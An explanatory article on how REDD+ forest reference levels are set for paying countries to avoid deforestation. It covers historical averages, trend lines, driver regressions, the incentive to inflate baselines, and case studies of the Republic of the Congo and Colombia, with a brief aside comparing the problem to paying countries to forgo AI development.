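# Setting reference levels for avoided deforestation, the incentive to inflate them, and what this means for paying countries to hold back AI development

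## What is a forest reference level, and why does the payment depend on it?

REDD+ is the United Nations framework for paying developing countries to keep carbon in their forests. REDD stands for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation, and the plus sign covers conservation, sustainable management and the regrowth of forest carbon. Governments negotiated the framework under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty behind the yearly climate summits. Climate Funds Update (2026), which tracks public climate money, attributes 12% to 20% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions to changes in land use, mainly deforestation.

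The sellers are the governments of forest countries, or sometimes of a single state or province. The buyers are mostly the governments of rich countries, which pay directly or through funds. Climate Funds Update counts $6.3 billion in donor pledges to the multilateral REDD+ funds since 2008, 49% of it from Norway. Brazil's Amazon Fund has the most approved money, at $1.2 billion. The World Bank's Forest Carbon Partnership Facility has paid ten countries $235 million for results, and the Green Climate Fund, which serves the UN convention, approved $156 million for Laos, Papua New Guinea and Uganda in 2025. Some of this money pays for preparation, such as maps, plans and trained staff, and the rest pays for results.

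A result, here, is an emission that did not happen. To count it one has to know what the country would have emitted without the payment, which is its counterfactual. Satellites can show how much forest fell last year, but no instrument can show how much would have fallen had nobody offered to pay. The parties therefore put an estimate in its place, the reference level: a yearly quantity of emissions against which they measure the country's results. Usually the country that hopes to receive the money draws the estimate up. (Anyone who wanted to pay a government for AI development that it forgoes would need a number of the same kind, and would have the same trouble getting it.)

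By late 2026, 67 countries had submitted reference levels and 25 had reported reductions against them totalling 14.69 billion tonnes, according to the UNFCCC's *REDD+ Web Platform*. At $5 a tonne, a common price, those reductions would cost about $73 billion. That is more than ten times what donors have pledged to the multilateral funds, so the funds cannot have paid for most of the reductions.

### The formula

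The member countries of the UN climate convention describe reference levels as "benchmarks for assessing each country's performance" and want them expressed in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per year (FAO, *Emerging approaches to Forest Reference Emission Levels and/or Forest Reference Levels*, 2014). UN documents distinguish a forest reference emission level (FREL), which counts only emissions, from a forest reference level (FRL), which may also count the carbon that growing trees take up.

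Most levels come from the country's own past. More than 80% of countries have used a historical average, write Gamarra, Yanai and Neeff (2026), in *Optimal durations of reference and crediting periods for estimating emission reductions*, though trends and models are possible too. The past years that supply the data form the reference period, often ten years long. The later years, in which someone measures emissions and compares them with the level, form the crediting period, often five. Two formulas then produce the payment:

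emissions = area cleared × emissions per hectare

payment = price × (level − measured emissions), or zero if emissions exceed the level

Emissions per hectare depend on the type of forest. *Emission Reduction Report for the Indonesia-Norway Partnership* (Prihatno, Margono and colleagues, 2020) used 464.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide for a hectare of primary dryland forest in Kalimantan and 221.3 tonnes for secondary swamp forest in Sulawesi. The Amazon Fund uses one figure for all its forest. Until 2011 that figure was 100 tonnes of carbon per hectare, or 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2012 the fund raised it to 132.2 tonnes of carbon to include roots, which made every hectare of avoided clearing worth a third more. FAO notes that even the new figure is near the bottom of the published range.

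Prices are low and usually fixed in advance. The Amazon Fund uses $5 a tonne. In *Financing of results-based payments for REDD+ mainstreaming proposal* (2024), the Green Climate Fund's board chose $8 for 2024 to 2027. The Norwegian government's first results-based contribution to Indonesia's environment fund was $56 million for 11.2 million tonnes, also $5 a tonne.

Suppose a country cleared 100,000 hectares of forest a year during its reference period, and each cleared hectare released 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Its reference level is 40 million tonnes a year. In the first year of the crediting period it clears 80,000 hectares and emits 32 million tonnes. That is 8 million tonnes below the reference level, so at $5 a tonne the country earns $40 million.

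Now suppose that beef prices had fallen, and that the country would have cleared only 90,000 hectares without the payment. Its counterfactual was then 36 million tonnes. Half of the 8 million tonnes are additional, meaning that the reduction would not have happened without the payment. The other half are over-crediting, and the donor has spent $20 million on forest that nobody was going to cut. The donor cannot know this, because it can see the reference level and the satellite pictures but not how much the country would have cleared without the payment.

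The table keeps the forest, the counterfactual and the measured emissions as they were, and changes only the level.

| Reference level (million tonnes) | Measured emissions (million tonnes) | Tonnes paid for (millions) | Payment at $5 | Additional tonnes (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32 | 0 | $0 | 4 |
| 36 | 32 | 4 | $20 million | 4 |
| 40 | 32 | 8 | $40 million | 4 |
| 44 | 32 | 12 | $60 million | 4 |

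### What an extra tonne in the level is worth

As long as emissions stay below the reference level, the country's net gain is *p*(*L* − *E*) − *C*, where *L* is the level, *E* is measured emissions, *p* is the price per tonne, and *C* is what conservation costs the country in rangers' wages and forgone farms and plantations. Raising *L* by one tonne adds *p* to the gain. Cutting *E* by one tonne does too, but the country has to subtract the cost of the cut. It therefore gains more from inflating the level whenever arguing for an extra tonne costs less than protecting one. The country in the example could earn a further $20 million by leaving another 10,000 hectares standing. It could earn the same sum, instead or as well, by getting its level raised from 40 to 44 million tonnes, which might take a consultant and a new choice of baseline years.

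A more generous reference level does not lead a country already in the scheme to conserve more. Angelsen (2008), in *How do we set the reference levels for REDD payments?*, shows that such a country will cut emissions until saving the next tonne costs as much as the buyer pays for it. That point depends on the price and the country's costs, not on *L*, so the extra money from a higher *L* is a transfer that buys no further cuts.

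If the donor's budget is fixed, a higher reference level also weakens the country's incentive to protect forest. A donor with $40 million could offer the country in the table $10 a tonne at a level of 36 million, but only $3.33 at a level of 44 million, so the country would have less reason to save the next hectare. Herold, Angelsen and colleagues (2012) argue in *A stepwise framework for developing REDD+ reference levels* that a lower starting point for payment allows a higher price to be paid from a given sum, provided the country still gains from the deal. Where companies buy the tonnes as carbon credits to cover their own pollution, over-crediting adds to total emissions, because some of the credits, known in the field as "hot air", do not match any real reduction.

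Herold and colleagues doubt that buyers can be depended on to challenge a high baseline, because donors, governments and project developers may all have an interest in one, since it makes any policy look more successful. For example, a development minister who has spent $60 million would rather announce a reduction of 12 million tonnes than one of 4 million.

### Levels that are too low

A reference level can also be set too low. In the top row of the table, the country has saved 10,000 hectares that would otherwise have been cleared, yet it earns nothing because its emissions are 2 million tonnes above the level. This is a real danger where clearing is increasing, since an average of past years then understates future clearing. Gamarra and colleagues point out that in such a country, a year with no change or a slight improvement can look like a failure when it was a success.

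Ebeling and Yasué (2008), in *Generating carbon finance through avoided deforestation*, found that reference levels based on historical averages favour countries that have cleared a lot of forest, such as Brazil and Ecuador. Guyana and Suriname, with most of their forest intact, would gain very little, as would Costa Rica and Chile, which had already slowed or reversed their losses. REDD+ is voluntary, so a country with a poor offer can stay out. Ranchers and loggers may then move there from countries that joined. Angelsen, Boucher and colleagues (2011), in *Modalities for REDD+ Reference Levels*, count this displacement, known as leakage, among the main risks of setting payment levels low.

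Even if first estimates of the reference level were too high as often as too low, the levels agreed in contracts would tend to be too high. A government has strong reason to protest or walk away if its level is too low, but to keep quiet and sign if it is too high.

### Forecast, benchmark and payment threshold

A good deal of the quarrelling over reference levels arises because people use one phrase for three different numbers.

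A forecast is an estimate of the counterfactual. It can be accurate or inaccurate, but it cannot be fair or unfair. A benchmark is the figure that governments have agreed to use when they judge performance, and they may agree on it for reasons that have little to do with prediction. The payment threshold, or crediting baseline, is the level of emissions below which the money starts. It may equal the forecast or lie below it, and if the bargaining goes badly for the buyer it may lie above. (Angelsen and colleagues call the threshold a compensation baseline and Herold and colleagues a financial incentives benchmark; the idea is the same.)

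Negotiators have been reluctant to distinguish the threshold for payment from the forecast. If the two can differ, the threshold can be lower, and forest countries would then make some reductions without pay. Herold and colleagues note that, for this reason, no UN decision recognises the distinction. Under the decisions, reference levels are benchmarks, and countries should take account of historical data but may adjust for "national circumstances", a term the decisions leave undefined.

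The problem with merging the numbers is easiest to see in the case of poor countries. Angelsen lists several arguments for giving them more generous levels. One is a prediction that clearing is likely to speed up in poor countries with a lot of forest, because they are often at an early stage of development. The others concern their weaker capacity to act, their smaller share of responsibility for the climate, and the wish to send them money. These other arguments may be excellent reasons to pay more, but they are not evidence that the countries would have cleared more forest. If negotiators add 4 million tonnes to a level out of fairness and an accountant later reads that level as a forecast, the accountant will count 4 million tonnes of development aid as avoided emissions.

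The word "additional" is also ambiguous, and Angelsen and colleagues give it two meanings. In the strict sense, the threshold must not exceed the counterfactual, so that every tonne the donor pays for is a real reduction. In the weaker sense, emissions only have to be lower than they would have been without the scheme. Every row of the table above passes the weaker test, including the one in which the donor pays for 12 million tonnes and gets 4 million. Only the rows at 30 and 36 million pass the strict test, which is the one that matters for judging what the money bought.

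The reference level Indonesia submitted to the UN, which passed technical assessment in 2016, uses data from 1990 to 2012, while the baseline for its payments from Norway uses data from 2006 to 2016, as Prihatno and colleagues explain. Both are based on past data, and neither is a forecast of what Indonesia would have cleared after 2016. Before Norway pays, the two governments deduct 35% from the measured reduction in emissions. *Detailed steps for calculating results based payments under the Indonesia-Norway forest partnership* (2020) assigns 20 points of this to uncertainty in the estimates and 15 to Indonesia's own ambition to cut emissions. Norway's first contribution covered 11.2 million tonnes after the deduction, which implies that Indonesia reported a reduction of about 17.2 million. The deduction lowers the payment per tonne but doesn't change the baseline, so adding a tonne to the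 baseline would still have earned Indonesia $3.25.

### The 2005 proposal

The idea of paying a country for cutting deforestation below its own past level goes back to an essay by Santilli, Moutinho and colleagues (2005), *Tropical Deforestation and the Kyoto Protocol*. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty then in force, let rich countries earn credits by planting trees in poor ones but gave no credits for leaving existing forest standing. The essay proposed "compensated reduction", in which a developing country could choose to bring its national deforestation below a historical average and afterwards receive certificates to sell to governments or investors. In return, the country would promise not to let deforestation rise again, and would have to make up any increase in the next period.

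Santilli and colleagues saw that countries could manipulate the baseline. They would accept any sufficiently long average of deforestation since the 1970s, provided the period ended before the scheme began, because otherwise a country could clear more forest first and be paid later for stopping. They were less worried about additionality. Deforestation was rising nearly everywhere, so they thought a country that reduced it need not prove that the fall would not have happened anyway. That assumption was soon tested in Brazil, where clearing dropped sharply after 2004. Herold and colleagues describe a debate, still open eight years later, over how much of the drop was due to good policy and how much to falling commodity prices and the world economic crisis.

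A cut-off date stops a country from raising its reference level by clearing more forest, but the country can still base the level on the past years when it cleared the most. The essay acknowledged that the choice of years would decide how much a country had to do to earn credit, and so would "necessarily be a political negotiation". It suggested the 1980s for the Amazon, while a companion article published by FAO used the 1990s. Gamarra and colleagues cite the essay for the incentive to choose a period of high deforestation. Angelsen had warned by 2008 that countries might choose whichever period brought them the most money.

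Even small changes in the reference level involve large sums. By the essay's figures, loggers and farmers cleared 18,165 square kilometres of the Brazilian Amazon in 2001 and 23,266 in 2002. No one would base a level on a single year, but using the 2002 figure instead of the 2001 figure would be worth about $935 million for every year of the crediting period, at 100 tonnes of carbon per hectare and $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

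## Why do averages, trends and models give different levels for the same forest?

Two analysts can agree about every hectare a country has cleared and still set different reference levels, because their records end where the crediting period begins and they have to make assumptions about what happens next. Teo, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainties in deforestation emission baseline methodologies and implications for carbon markets*, sort the usual methods into historical averages, functions of time, and models of what drives deforestation.

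An analyst using a historical average takes the mean yearly emissions over the reference period and carries it forward as a flat line. Guatemala, for example, proposed to the UNFCCC a level equal to its average yearly net emissions for 2006 to 2016. Anyone who uses an average assumes that the pressure on the forest from crop prices, new roads, population and weak policing will stay about as strong as it was during the reference period.

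The commonest function of time is a straight line:

clearing in year *t* = *a* + *b* × *t*

The analyst chooses *a* and *b* to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the yearly figures, then extends the line into the crediting period. This assumes that the area cleared each year will keep changing by the same amount, *b* hectares. Some analysts fit a curve instead, which assumes that the bend will continue too.

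A regression on drivers takes more work. A driver is anything that makes clearing more or less likely, and the analyst collects figures on several of them, for many places or years, along with the clearing that occurred. A statistical program then estimates how much clearing goes with each driver:

clearing = *c* + *w*₁ × driver 1 + *w*₂ × driver 2 + …

To forecast deforestation, the analyst enters the drivers' expected values for the crediting period. Teo and colleagues used up to twelve drivers, including slope, rainfall, income per head, population density, and the share of land under farms, mines and plantations. The method depends on the weights (the *w*s) staying the same and on someone being able to predict the drivers. Suppose a regression finds that each $100 increase in the price of a tonne of beef is associated with another 2,000 hectares of clearing a year. A ministry that expects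 the price to rise by $300 will add 6,000 hectares a year to its forecast, while one that expects a steady price will add nothing. Even if the regression is sound, any error in the beef forecast will carry over into the reference level.

### One forest, three levels

In an invented country, forest clearing rose from 50,000 to 86,000 hectares a year over ten years, in equal steps of 4,000. Each cleared hectare releases 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In the five-year crediting period that follows, the country clears 80,000 hectares and emits 40 million tonnes each year.

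| Method | Clearing expected (hectares a year) | Level (million tonnes a year) | Result | Yearly payment at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year average | 68,000 | 34 | 6 million tonnes above the level | $0 |
| Average of the last five years | 78,000 | 39 | 1 million tonnes above the level | $0 |
| Straight line, averaged over the next five years | 98,000 | 49 | 9 million tonnes below the level | $45 million |

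The same 40 million tonnes count as a failure, a near miss or a large success depending on the reference level, and even ten years of perfect records can't show which level is right. If clearing would have kept rising without payments, the trend line is right, and under either average the country loses money it has earned. But the loggers may already have reached the last of the accessible forest, in which case clearing would have stopped at 80,000 hectares without payments. The country would then have prevented no clearing, yet under the trend line it would still receive $45 million a year.

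If the same series ran in reverse, with clearing falling from 86,000 to 50,000 hectares a year, the ten-year average would still be 68,000 hectares, or 34 million tonnes. If the decline then continued without any new effort, the country would clear an average of 38,000 hectares a year over the next five years and emit 19 million tonnes a year. Measured against the ten-year average, it would receive unearned credit for 15 million tonnes a year, worth $75 million. Using an average of the last five years would cut that credit to 10 million tonnes a year, and projecting the straight-line trend would eliminate it.

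The size of the error follows from the calendar. The midpoint of a ten-year reference period lies seven and a half years before the midpoint of the five-year crediting period that follows it. An average is therefore out of date by seven and a half years of trend, which at 4,000 hectares a year makes 30,000 hectares, or 15 million tonnes. In general, for a reference period of *n*r years and a crediting period of *n*c years,

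error from trend = *b* × (*n*r + *n*c) / 2

One remedy is to recalculate the average after each crediting period. Griscom, Shoch and colleagues (2009), in *Implications of REDD baseline methods for different country circumstances*, suggest that this would relieve the need for elaborate models. Recalculation keeps the error from growing, but the error lasts as long as emissions keep declining. In the declining country, the second ten-year average would be 24 million tonnes, but emissions would by then have dropped to 9 million, so the country would again receive credit for 15 million tonnes a year without doing anything to earn it. If the level had stayed at 34 million, the unearned credit would have grown to 25 million tonnes a year.

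Straight lines have a different weakness, which is that one unusual year can change them a lot. If fires had added 20,000 hectares to the last year of the rising series, the ten-year average would go up by 1 million tonnes and the five-year average by 2 million. The extended line would go up by 5 million, worth $25 million a year, because it would become steeper as well as higher. Lines also give impossible results if they are extended far enough. In the declining country, clearing would drop below zero in the thirteenth year after the reference period.

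### Which countries use which

*Forest Reference Levels and REDD+ results submitted to the UNFCCC*, Sandker's (2018) overview for FAO, lists 34 countries by method. Of these, 27 used simple averages, including Brazil, Indonesia, India, Mexico and Ghana. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Peru, Papua New Guinea and Suriname used a linear projection. Colombia, Guyana and the Republic of the Congo adjusted their historical figures, and Viet Nam did so only for newly planted forest. No country is listed under a regression on drivers. Entries can go out of date because countries can revise their levels. Guyana and Panama were among seven countries that sent the UNFCCC new or updated levels for assessment in 2025 (UNFCCC, 2025).

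Papua New Guinea has calculated its level both as a trend and as an average. Its first submission, in January 2017, projected the emissions of 2001 to 2013 along a straight line to 2018. To seek payment from the Green Climate Fund, it then followed the fund's scorecard and recalculated the level as an average from the same historical data, so the two levels differ only because of the method. PNG REDD+'s *First Forest Reference Level (FRL1) 2014-2018* sets out both versions.

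The government's case for the trend line was reasonable. PNG REDD+'s *Approach Towards Establishing The Forest Reference Level* explains that an average rests on a strong assumption that the drivers stay at about the same level, and that it might be too high for a country with falling emissions. The same document notes that a few countries had projected an increase and none had yet projected a decrease. The state of the world's forests does not easily explain this. Gamarra and colleagues, whose satellite data cover 71 tropical countries and territories, found a downward trend in 21 of them and an upward trend in only 6. If countries chose the method that best fitted their own history, we would expect more falling lines than rising ones. Whatever their motives (a later section deals with governments that choose a method or period for the money), the countries with falling emissions kept using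 averages, which gave them higher reference levels than a falling trend line would have.

### How many years to average

A country that uses an average still needs to know how many years to include, and the main standards differ. The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility's Carbon Fund asks for ten years. Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART) and Verra, two bodies that certify carbon credits for sale, ask for about five. Gamarra and colleagues compare the rules as follows.

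| Standard or framework | Reference period | Crediting period |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Carbon Partnership Facility's Carbon Fund | 10 years, unless the country can justify another length | Flexible, often 5 years |
| ART's standard, TREES | 5 years | 5 years |
| Verra's jurisdictional standard | 4 to 6 years | 4 to 6 years |
| Reports to the UN climate convention | Flexible, often 10 years | Flexible, often 5 years |

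TREES requires the five years to be those just before the crediting period, according to ICVCM (2026), a council that vets carbon-credit standards. ART kept the five-year average in the 2025 draft of the third version of TREES.

Clearing varies from year to year with fires, elections and prices, and a long average smooths out this noise. In the nine states of the Brazilian Amazon between 1991 and 2005, Griscom and colleagues found that the highest year in a five-year block typically had about one and a half times the block's average clearing, and the lowest about two-thirds of it. (This leaves out Amapá, which cleared so little that its percentages varied a lot.) A country that based its level on one or two such years would be relying on luck. But a long average also includes years when the pressure on the forest may have been quite different, so a short one is better where there is a trend.

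A little algebra shows how the two considerations trade off. Suppose clearing follows a straight trend of *b* hectares a year, and that random yearly swings with a standard deviation of σ come on top, each independent of the last. The trend error is the one given above. The typical error from noise is

error from noise = σ × √(1/*n*r + 1/*n*c)

A longer reference period reduces the noise error but increases the trend error. With a five-year crediting period, the sum of the two squared errors is smallest at ten reference years if σ is about 27 times *b*, and at five if σ is about 11 times *b*. So ten years suits a country whose clearing drifts by 1% a year but swings by 27%. For the invented country above, with its trend of 4,000 hectares a year, ten years would be right only if clearing also swung by about 110,000 hectares, which is more than the country clears. Lengthening the reference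 period doesn't reduce the noise in the crediting period itself, because the 1/*n*c term stays in the formula.

Gamarra and colleagues tested what happens with real forests. They took yearly satellite estimates of clearing in tropical moist forest from 1990 to 2025, placed a hypothetical reference period and crediting period side by side, and slid the pair along the 36 years one year at a time. For each country and each pair of lengths they calculated

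discrepancy = Σ |*D*c − *D*r| / Σ *D*r

where *D*r is the average yearly clearing in the reference period, *D*c is the average in the crediting period right after it, and the sums run over all positions of the pair. A discrepancy of 50% means that clearing in the later period typically differed from the earlier average by half of that average. (For the single pair of periods in the invented country, 30,000 hectares over 68,000 gives 44%, with no noise at all.)

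The average discrepancy across the 71 countries and territories was lowest, at 51%, with 12 reference years and 7 crediting years. The common combination of 10 reference years and 5 crediting years gave 56%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the lowest. Using 5 years for each, as under TREES, gave 69%. Most REDD+ programmes that report to the UN convention show emissions 10% to 40% below their reference level, so a typical reported reduction is smaller than the typical difference between one period and the next.

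Choosing separate reference periods for countries with and without a trend reduced the average discrepancy only from 52% to 50%. The 27 countries with a trend did best with a reference period of only 3 years, for a crediting period of 5, and the 44 without one did best with 14. The discrepancy was slightly lower in the countries with a trend, and Gamarra and colleagues conclude that noise probably accounts for more of the discrepancy than trend does.

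When Gamarra and colleagues let each country have its own best pair of lengths, the discrepancy dropped to 11%. The best lengths ranged from 1 year to 34, and some rested on very few positions of the sliding pair. They found all of these lengths by looking back over the whole record. A government that has to fix its level in 2027 can't choose this way, because it does not know which length will turn out best for 2027 to 2031. Gamarra and colleagues treat the exercise as theoretical.

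Part of the 51% average discrepancy is real success rather than error, because some of the countries reduced their deforestation on purpose. The average also gives a small territory the same weight as Brazil, although small forests tend to have more erratic records. Older satellite images are poorer, so a longer reference period loses some accuracy, and the discrepancy does not capture this loss.

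A buyer has another reason to doubt that twelve years is the best period. The discrepancy treats levels that are too high and too low as equally bad, but the buyer overpays only when the level is too high. Countries where clearing is falling outnumber those where it is rising by three and a half to one, so trends alone would make a long average too high more often than too low. In the declining country above, the five-year average was less accurate than a straight line but still saved the buyer $25 million a year compared with the ten-year average. The evidence therefore supports using ten years rather than five for a typical noisy country, but five for a country whose clearing has been falling steadily for a decade.

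### How far the choice of method moves the result

Griscom and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this, when governments were still arguing over the rules. They imagined that REDD+ had begun in 2000 and that tropical countries had cut their emissions from deforestation to 10% below what they reported for 2000 to 2005. The reported emissions were therefore the true counterfactual. They then used 1990s data on 56 countries to calculate how many credits countries would have received for that cut under each of seven proposed rules.

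The credits ranged over two orders of magnitude. Three rules that stayed close to the historical average gave somewhat fewer credits than the real reduction. A rule from the Terrestrial Carbon Group, which let countries sell a yearly share of their remaining forest carbon outside protected areas, produced ten times the real reduction. Another proposal set a band of 20% on either side of the historical average. In one version, countries earned partial credit inside the band, which gave about twice the real reduction. In the other, they could sell nothing until emissions fell below the band, which gave no usable credits.

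The simple average came out well partly because total emissions happened to rise by only 2.5% between the two periods. But if a country cuts its emissions by 10%, a level that is only 2.5% too low removes a quarter of its credits, and one that is 2.5% too high adds a quarter. The error in the credits is the percentage error in the level divided by the percentage reduction, so a forecast that would satisfy most economists can be useless for paying a country that has made a modest improvement.

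The group totals also hid errors in opposite directions. The simple average gave too many credits to the countries with the most forest and the least clearing, because their clearing had gone down, and too few to the countries that were clearing fastest. A popular theory, the forest transition, holds that clearing speeds up as a heavily forested country develops and slows once little forest remains. Griscom and colleagues found some support for it among countries in the middle of the range and none at either end. Relying on it to predict a rise in clearing in the most forested countries would have made their levels less accurate.

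Their data were too coarse to test straight-line trends or regressions. Teo and colleagues tested both, on a far larger scale. They read 55 submissions to the UN convention and 34 project documents to see which methods people used. They then applied the permitted combinations, about four billion, to 2,794 countries, states and provinces worldwide. The combinations varied the projection method, the forest map, the length of the reference period (5 to 15 years) and the estimates of carbon per hectare.

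For the median jurisdiction, the standard deviation of the resulting levels was 171% of their mean. If the average answer was 10 million tonnes, a typical answer might lie 17 million tonnes away from it. No negotiator has that much freedom, because the combinations include reference periods that start in different decades and curves that hardly anyone would accept for a real programme. Many of the jurisdictions are also small, which tends to increase the spread. The ranking of the causes is more informative than the total spread. The projection method mattered most, by a wide margin, followed by the forest map and then the number of years. The estimates of carbon in trees and soil, on which countries spend a good deal of their technical effort, mattered much less.

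Teo and colleagues also tested each method by fitting it to one period and comparing its prediction with clearing in the following period of the same length. They divided the error by the actual figure and found a median of 0.778. Where loggers and farmers cleared 100,000 hectares, a typical forecast was therefore wrong by about 78,000. The projections' statistical margins were far narrower, with a median of about 25%, so a country could follow the usual procedure for reporting uncertainty and still lead a buyer to think its forecast was much more accurate than it was.

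The regressions on drivers had significantly smaller errors than either the averages or the functions of time, and their results varied less between specifications. Teo and colleagues found that fitting a separate regression for each region, rather than one for the whole world, made little difference to accuracy. These results are the best evidence that models predict better, but they may overstate the models' advantage because the study used mining data from 2019 for every year. A forecast for 2010 could therefore draw on the locations of mines that companies had not yet dug.

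### Better forecasts or simpler ones

Even if regressions predict better, they give a country more choices when it draws up its reference level. Twelve possible drivers of deforestation give 4,095 sets of variables to choose from, and the country must also choose a forest map, a reference period and a forecast of the price of beef. Many of those sets would fit the past about equally well but give different forecasts. Griscom and colleagues warned in 2009 that the opportunities to game the system grow with the complexity of the model and with the use of inputs other than actual emissions. A reviewer who suspects a regression has to rebuild it, and will then probably end up in an argument about which variables belong in it that neither side can win outright.

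An average is crude, but a sceptic can check it in an afternoon with a public satellite map and a spreadsheet. If the standard also fixes the years and the map, there is little left to dispute, which matters a good deal when each tonne earns $5. The average can still be inaccurate, and its errors need not cancel out between countries. Schneider, Lauer and colleagues (2025), in *Inputs to the draft ART TREES 3.0 standard*, point out that a country whose clearing is falling for external reasons can issue a vast number of credits without doing anything, while a country with rising clearing may issue none even if its policies work. The credits on the market will therefore come disproportionately from levels that were too high. They want researchers to explore models of what drives deforestation as an alternative, but are unsure whether these would be more accurate in practice.

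Averaging many regressions can remove some of the freedom that comes from choosing one set of drivers. Teo and colleagues ran 300 regressions, each with a random selection of 3 to 11 drivers, and took the mean. For the worldwide model, this reduced the spread of the results from 66% to 61%. It did not make the forecasts significantly more accurate, but it leaves a consultant much less scope to pick the one set of drivers that yields 49 million tonnes. Few forest ministries, however, could carry out the calculation themselves or explain it to a finance minister.

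For setting payments, the fixed average seems the safer choice as long as the country being paid calculates its own level. Its errors are large but roughly predictable, since it is too high after deforestation has fallen and too low after it has risen. A regression is more useful as a check on the average, particularly when a country is about to be paid for a decline already under way. Teo and colleagues propose that standards could require countries to show how their level changes under other permitted methods. Gamarra, Yanai and Neeff, in *Quantifying Period-Selection Uncertainty in EO-Derived Deforestation Baselines for Carbon Accounting*, want each submission to be required to include the error from the choice of period. The invented country would then have to report 34, 39 and 49 million tonnes side by side, and a donor could ask why it chose 49 million.

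## When may a country set its level above its own history?

Averages, trends and regressions all start from a country's historical record. Under the UN rules, a country can also adjust for national circumstances by adding tonnes to its historical level for a road, mine or plantation that doesn't exist yet. FAO explains that a country that adjusts should submit details of how it considered those circumstances, but the rules don't limit the size of the addition. Few countries make such an adjustment, but the Republic of the Congo added 85% to its historical emissions in its first submission.

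### A forest that hardly anyone has cleared

Adjustment matters most to countries that have a great deal of forest and have cleared little of it. Suppose farmers and miners in such a country clear 10,000 hectares a year, releasing 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a new railway would raise this to 30,000 hectares. The government hires rangers and holds clearing to 20,000. It has prevented 5 million tonnes of emissions, but it earns nothing because it still emits 10 million tonnes against a historical level of 5 million. To earn anything, it would have to prevent the whole increase and then cut clearing below 10,000 hectares. Angelsen showed that a higher level does not make a country conserve more if it is already earning payments, but it would in this case, because without it the country is paid nothing for the emissions its rangers prevent.

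Whether clearing rises sharply in such countries varies from place to place. Griscom and colleagues found that it had fallen in the most forested ones. *Questioning emissions-based approaches for the definition of REDD+ deforestation baselines* (Dezécache, Salles and Hérault, 2018) cites later satellite maps of the Guiana Shield, in the north-east of South America, where gold miners were clearing forest at a rapidly increasing rate.

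The forecast is suspect because it comes from the government that will collect the money. Often the same government also controls the event it is forecasting, since it grants the concessions and approves the mines. It can easily add a plantation to a development plan, but planting one takes investors, workers and a port. Even a sincere plan may well list more projects than anyone will build, because ministries write these plans partly to attract investors. If the money for a project never arrives, the donor pays to protect forest that was in no danger.

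### The Republic of the Congo

The Republic of the Congo, the smaller of the two Congos, lost 145,000 hectares of forest between 2000 and 2012, or about 0.05% a year. Its emissions from clearing, logging and fuelwood averaged 19.2 million tonnes a year. The government added 16.3 million tonnes to this and proposed a level of 35.5 million tonnes a year for 2015 to 2020, according to the UNFCCC's *Report of the technical assessment of the proposed forest reference emission level* (2017). The government cited its national development plan, which called for more coffee, cocoa, palm oil and food crops, and for iron mines. Most of the addition was for forest that the government was granting to farming companies.

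The two experts who assessed the level for the UNFCCC had a good many objections:

- The government assumed that companies would clear every hectare of their farming concessions within five years. It gave no figures for how much of its recent concessions anyone had actually cleared, or how quickly.
- It made no allowance for villagers who would give up slash-and-burn farming to work on the plantations, or for the carbon that the new palms and cocoa trees would absorb.
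- It added the new farms and mines in full, although the historical average already included some clearing for farms and mines. The government replied that it had granted no large concessions in those years.
- It assumed that none of ten new logging concessions would obtain a certificate of sustainable management, compared with 33% by area in the past. Logging there had not yet begun, and a company can only obtain the certificate once it has put sustainable management into practice.

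(The development scenario also mentions 10 million hectares of deforestation. At the country's own carbon densities that would release more than twenty times the amount it added, so the figure probably describes land suitable for farming.)

Congo's second level gives a rough check on the forecast. It is 31.7 million tonnes a year, including a new adjustment of 13.8 million, according to the UNFCCC's *Report on the technical assessment of the proposed forest reference emission level* (2025). The remaining 17.9 million tonnes is the measured average for 2017 to 2021, which is half what the government had forecast and slightly less than the average for 2000 to 2012. The comparison is loose because Congo had since changed its maps, added soil carbon and gases from fires, and subtracted the carbon in the crops that replace forest. Still, at $5 a tonne, the country would have earned about $88 million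 a year against its first level and less than $7 million against its 2000 to 2012 average.

Of 95 sample plots in Congo where forest disappeared between 2016 and 2022, small-scale farming and forestry accounted for 88, and roads and buildings for another 6. Large plantations and mines had hardly arrived. Good policy may have kept them out, since Congo adopted a national REDD+ strategy in 2017 and received donor money for it, but a shortage of investors would explain the pattern at least as well.

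The second adjustment, which adds 77% to the measured average, draws on the next development plan, for 2022 to 2026. That plan includes metalworks, several roads and special economic zones, two of which cover 1.1 million hectares in forested areas. The government did not explain in its submission how these plans led to the figure, and supplied the details only when the assessors asked.

### Colombia

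Colombia had a different kind of reason, which was that it expected clearing to surge once the FARC guerrillas left the forest. The guerrillas, who signed a peace agreement with the government in 2016, had kept settlers and ranchers out of much of the forest they held. Colombia's emissions from deforestation had averaged 91.7 million tonnes a year from 2008 to 2017. It set a level that rose from 120.8 million tonnes in 2018 to 140.7 million in 2022, or 32% to 54% above that average (the UNFCCC's *Report on the technical assessment of the proposed forest reference emission level* (2022)).

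Colombia calculated the increase with a logistic curve, in which clearing speeds up at first, then slows as the forest within reach runs out. The curve depended on the area of forest at risk and the rate of deforestation in 2016 and 2017. The area at risk left out steep or roadless land, specially managed forest and a minimum reserve in each region. Satellites had already recorded the clearing used in the forecast, but the forecast relied heavily on a short period. Colombia then took the lower end of the model's margin of error. For its first level, which covered only the Amazon, it had added 10% based on expert judgment.

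The UNFCCC's *Technical report on the technical analysis of the technical annex* (2026) gives the results, measured against a level that Colombia had lowered slightly to correct an error. Subtracting the results from that level gives the emissions.

| Year | Adjusted level (million tonnes) | Measured emissions (million tonnes) | Result (million tonnes below the level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 118.6 | 134.1 | −15.5 |
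| 2019 | 124.7 | 115.7 | 9.0 |
| 2020 | 130.2 | 125.0 | 5.2 |
| 2021 | 134.7 | 127.1 | 7.6 |
| 2022 | 138.2 | 101.7 | 36.6 |

Colombia's emissions exceeded the historical average in all five years, by 29 million tonnes on average. Unless its conservation efforts increased clearing, emissions without them would have been at least as high, so a purely historical level would have been much too low. The adjusted level was only 9 million tonnes above measured emissions. Colombia's numbers support an adjustment more strongly than Congo's count against one, because emissions below a forecast can mean either that the forecast was too high or that the policy worked.

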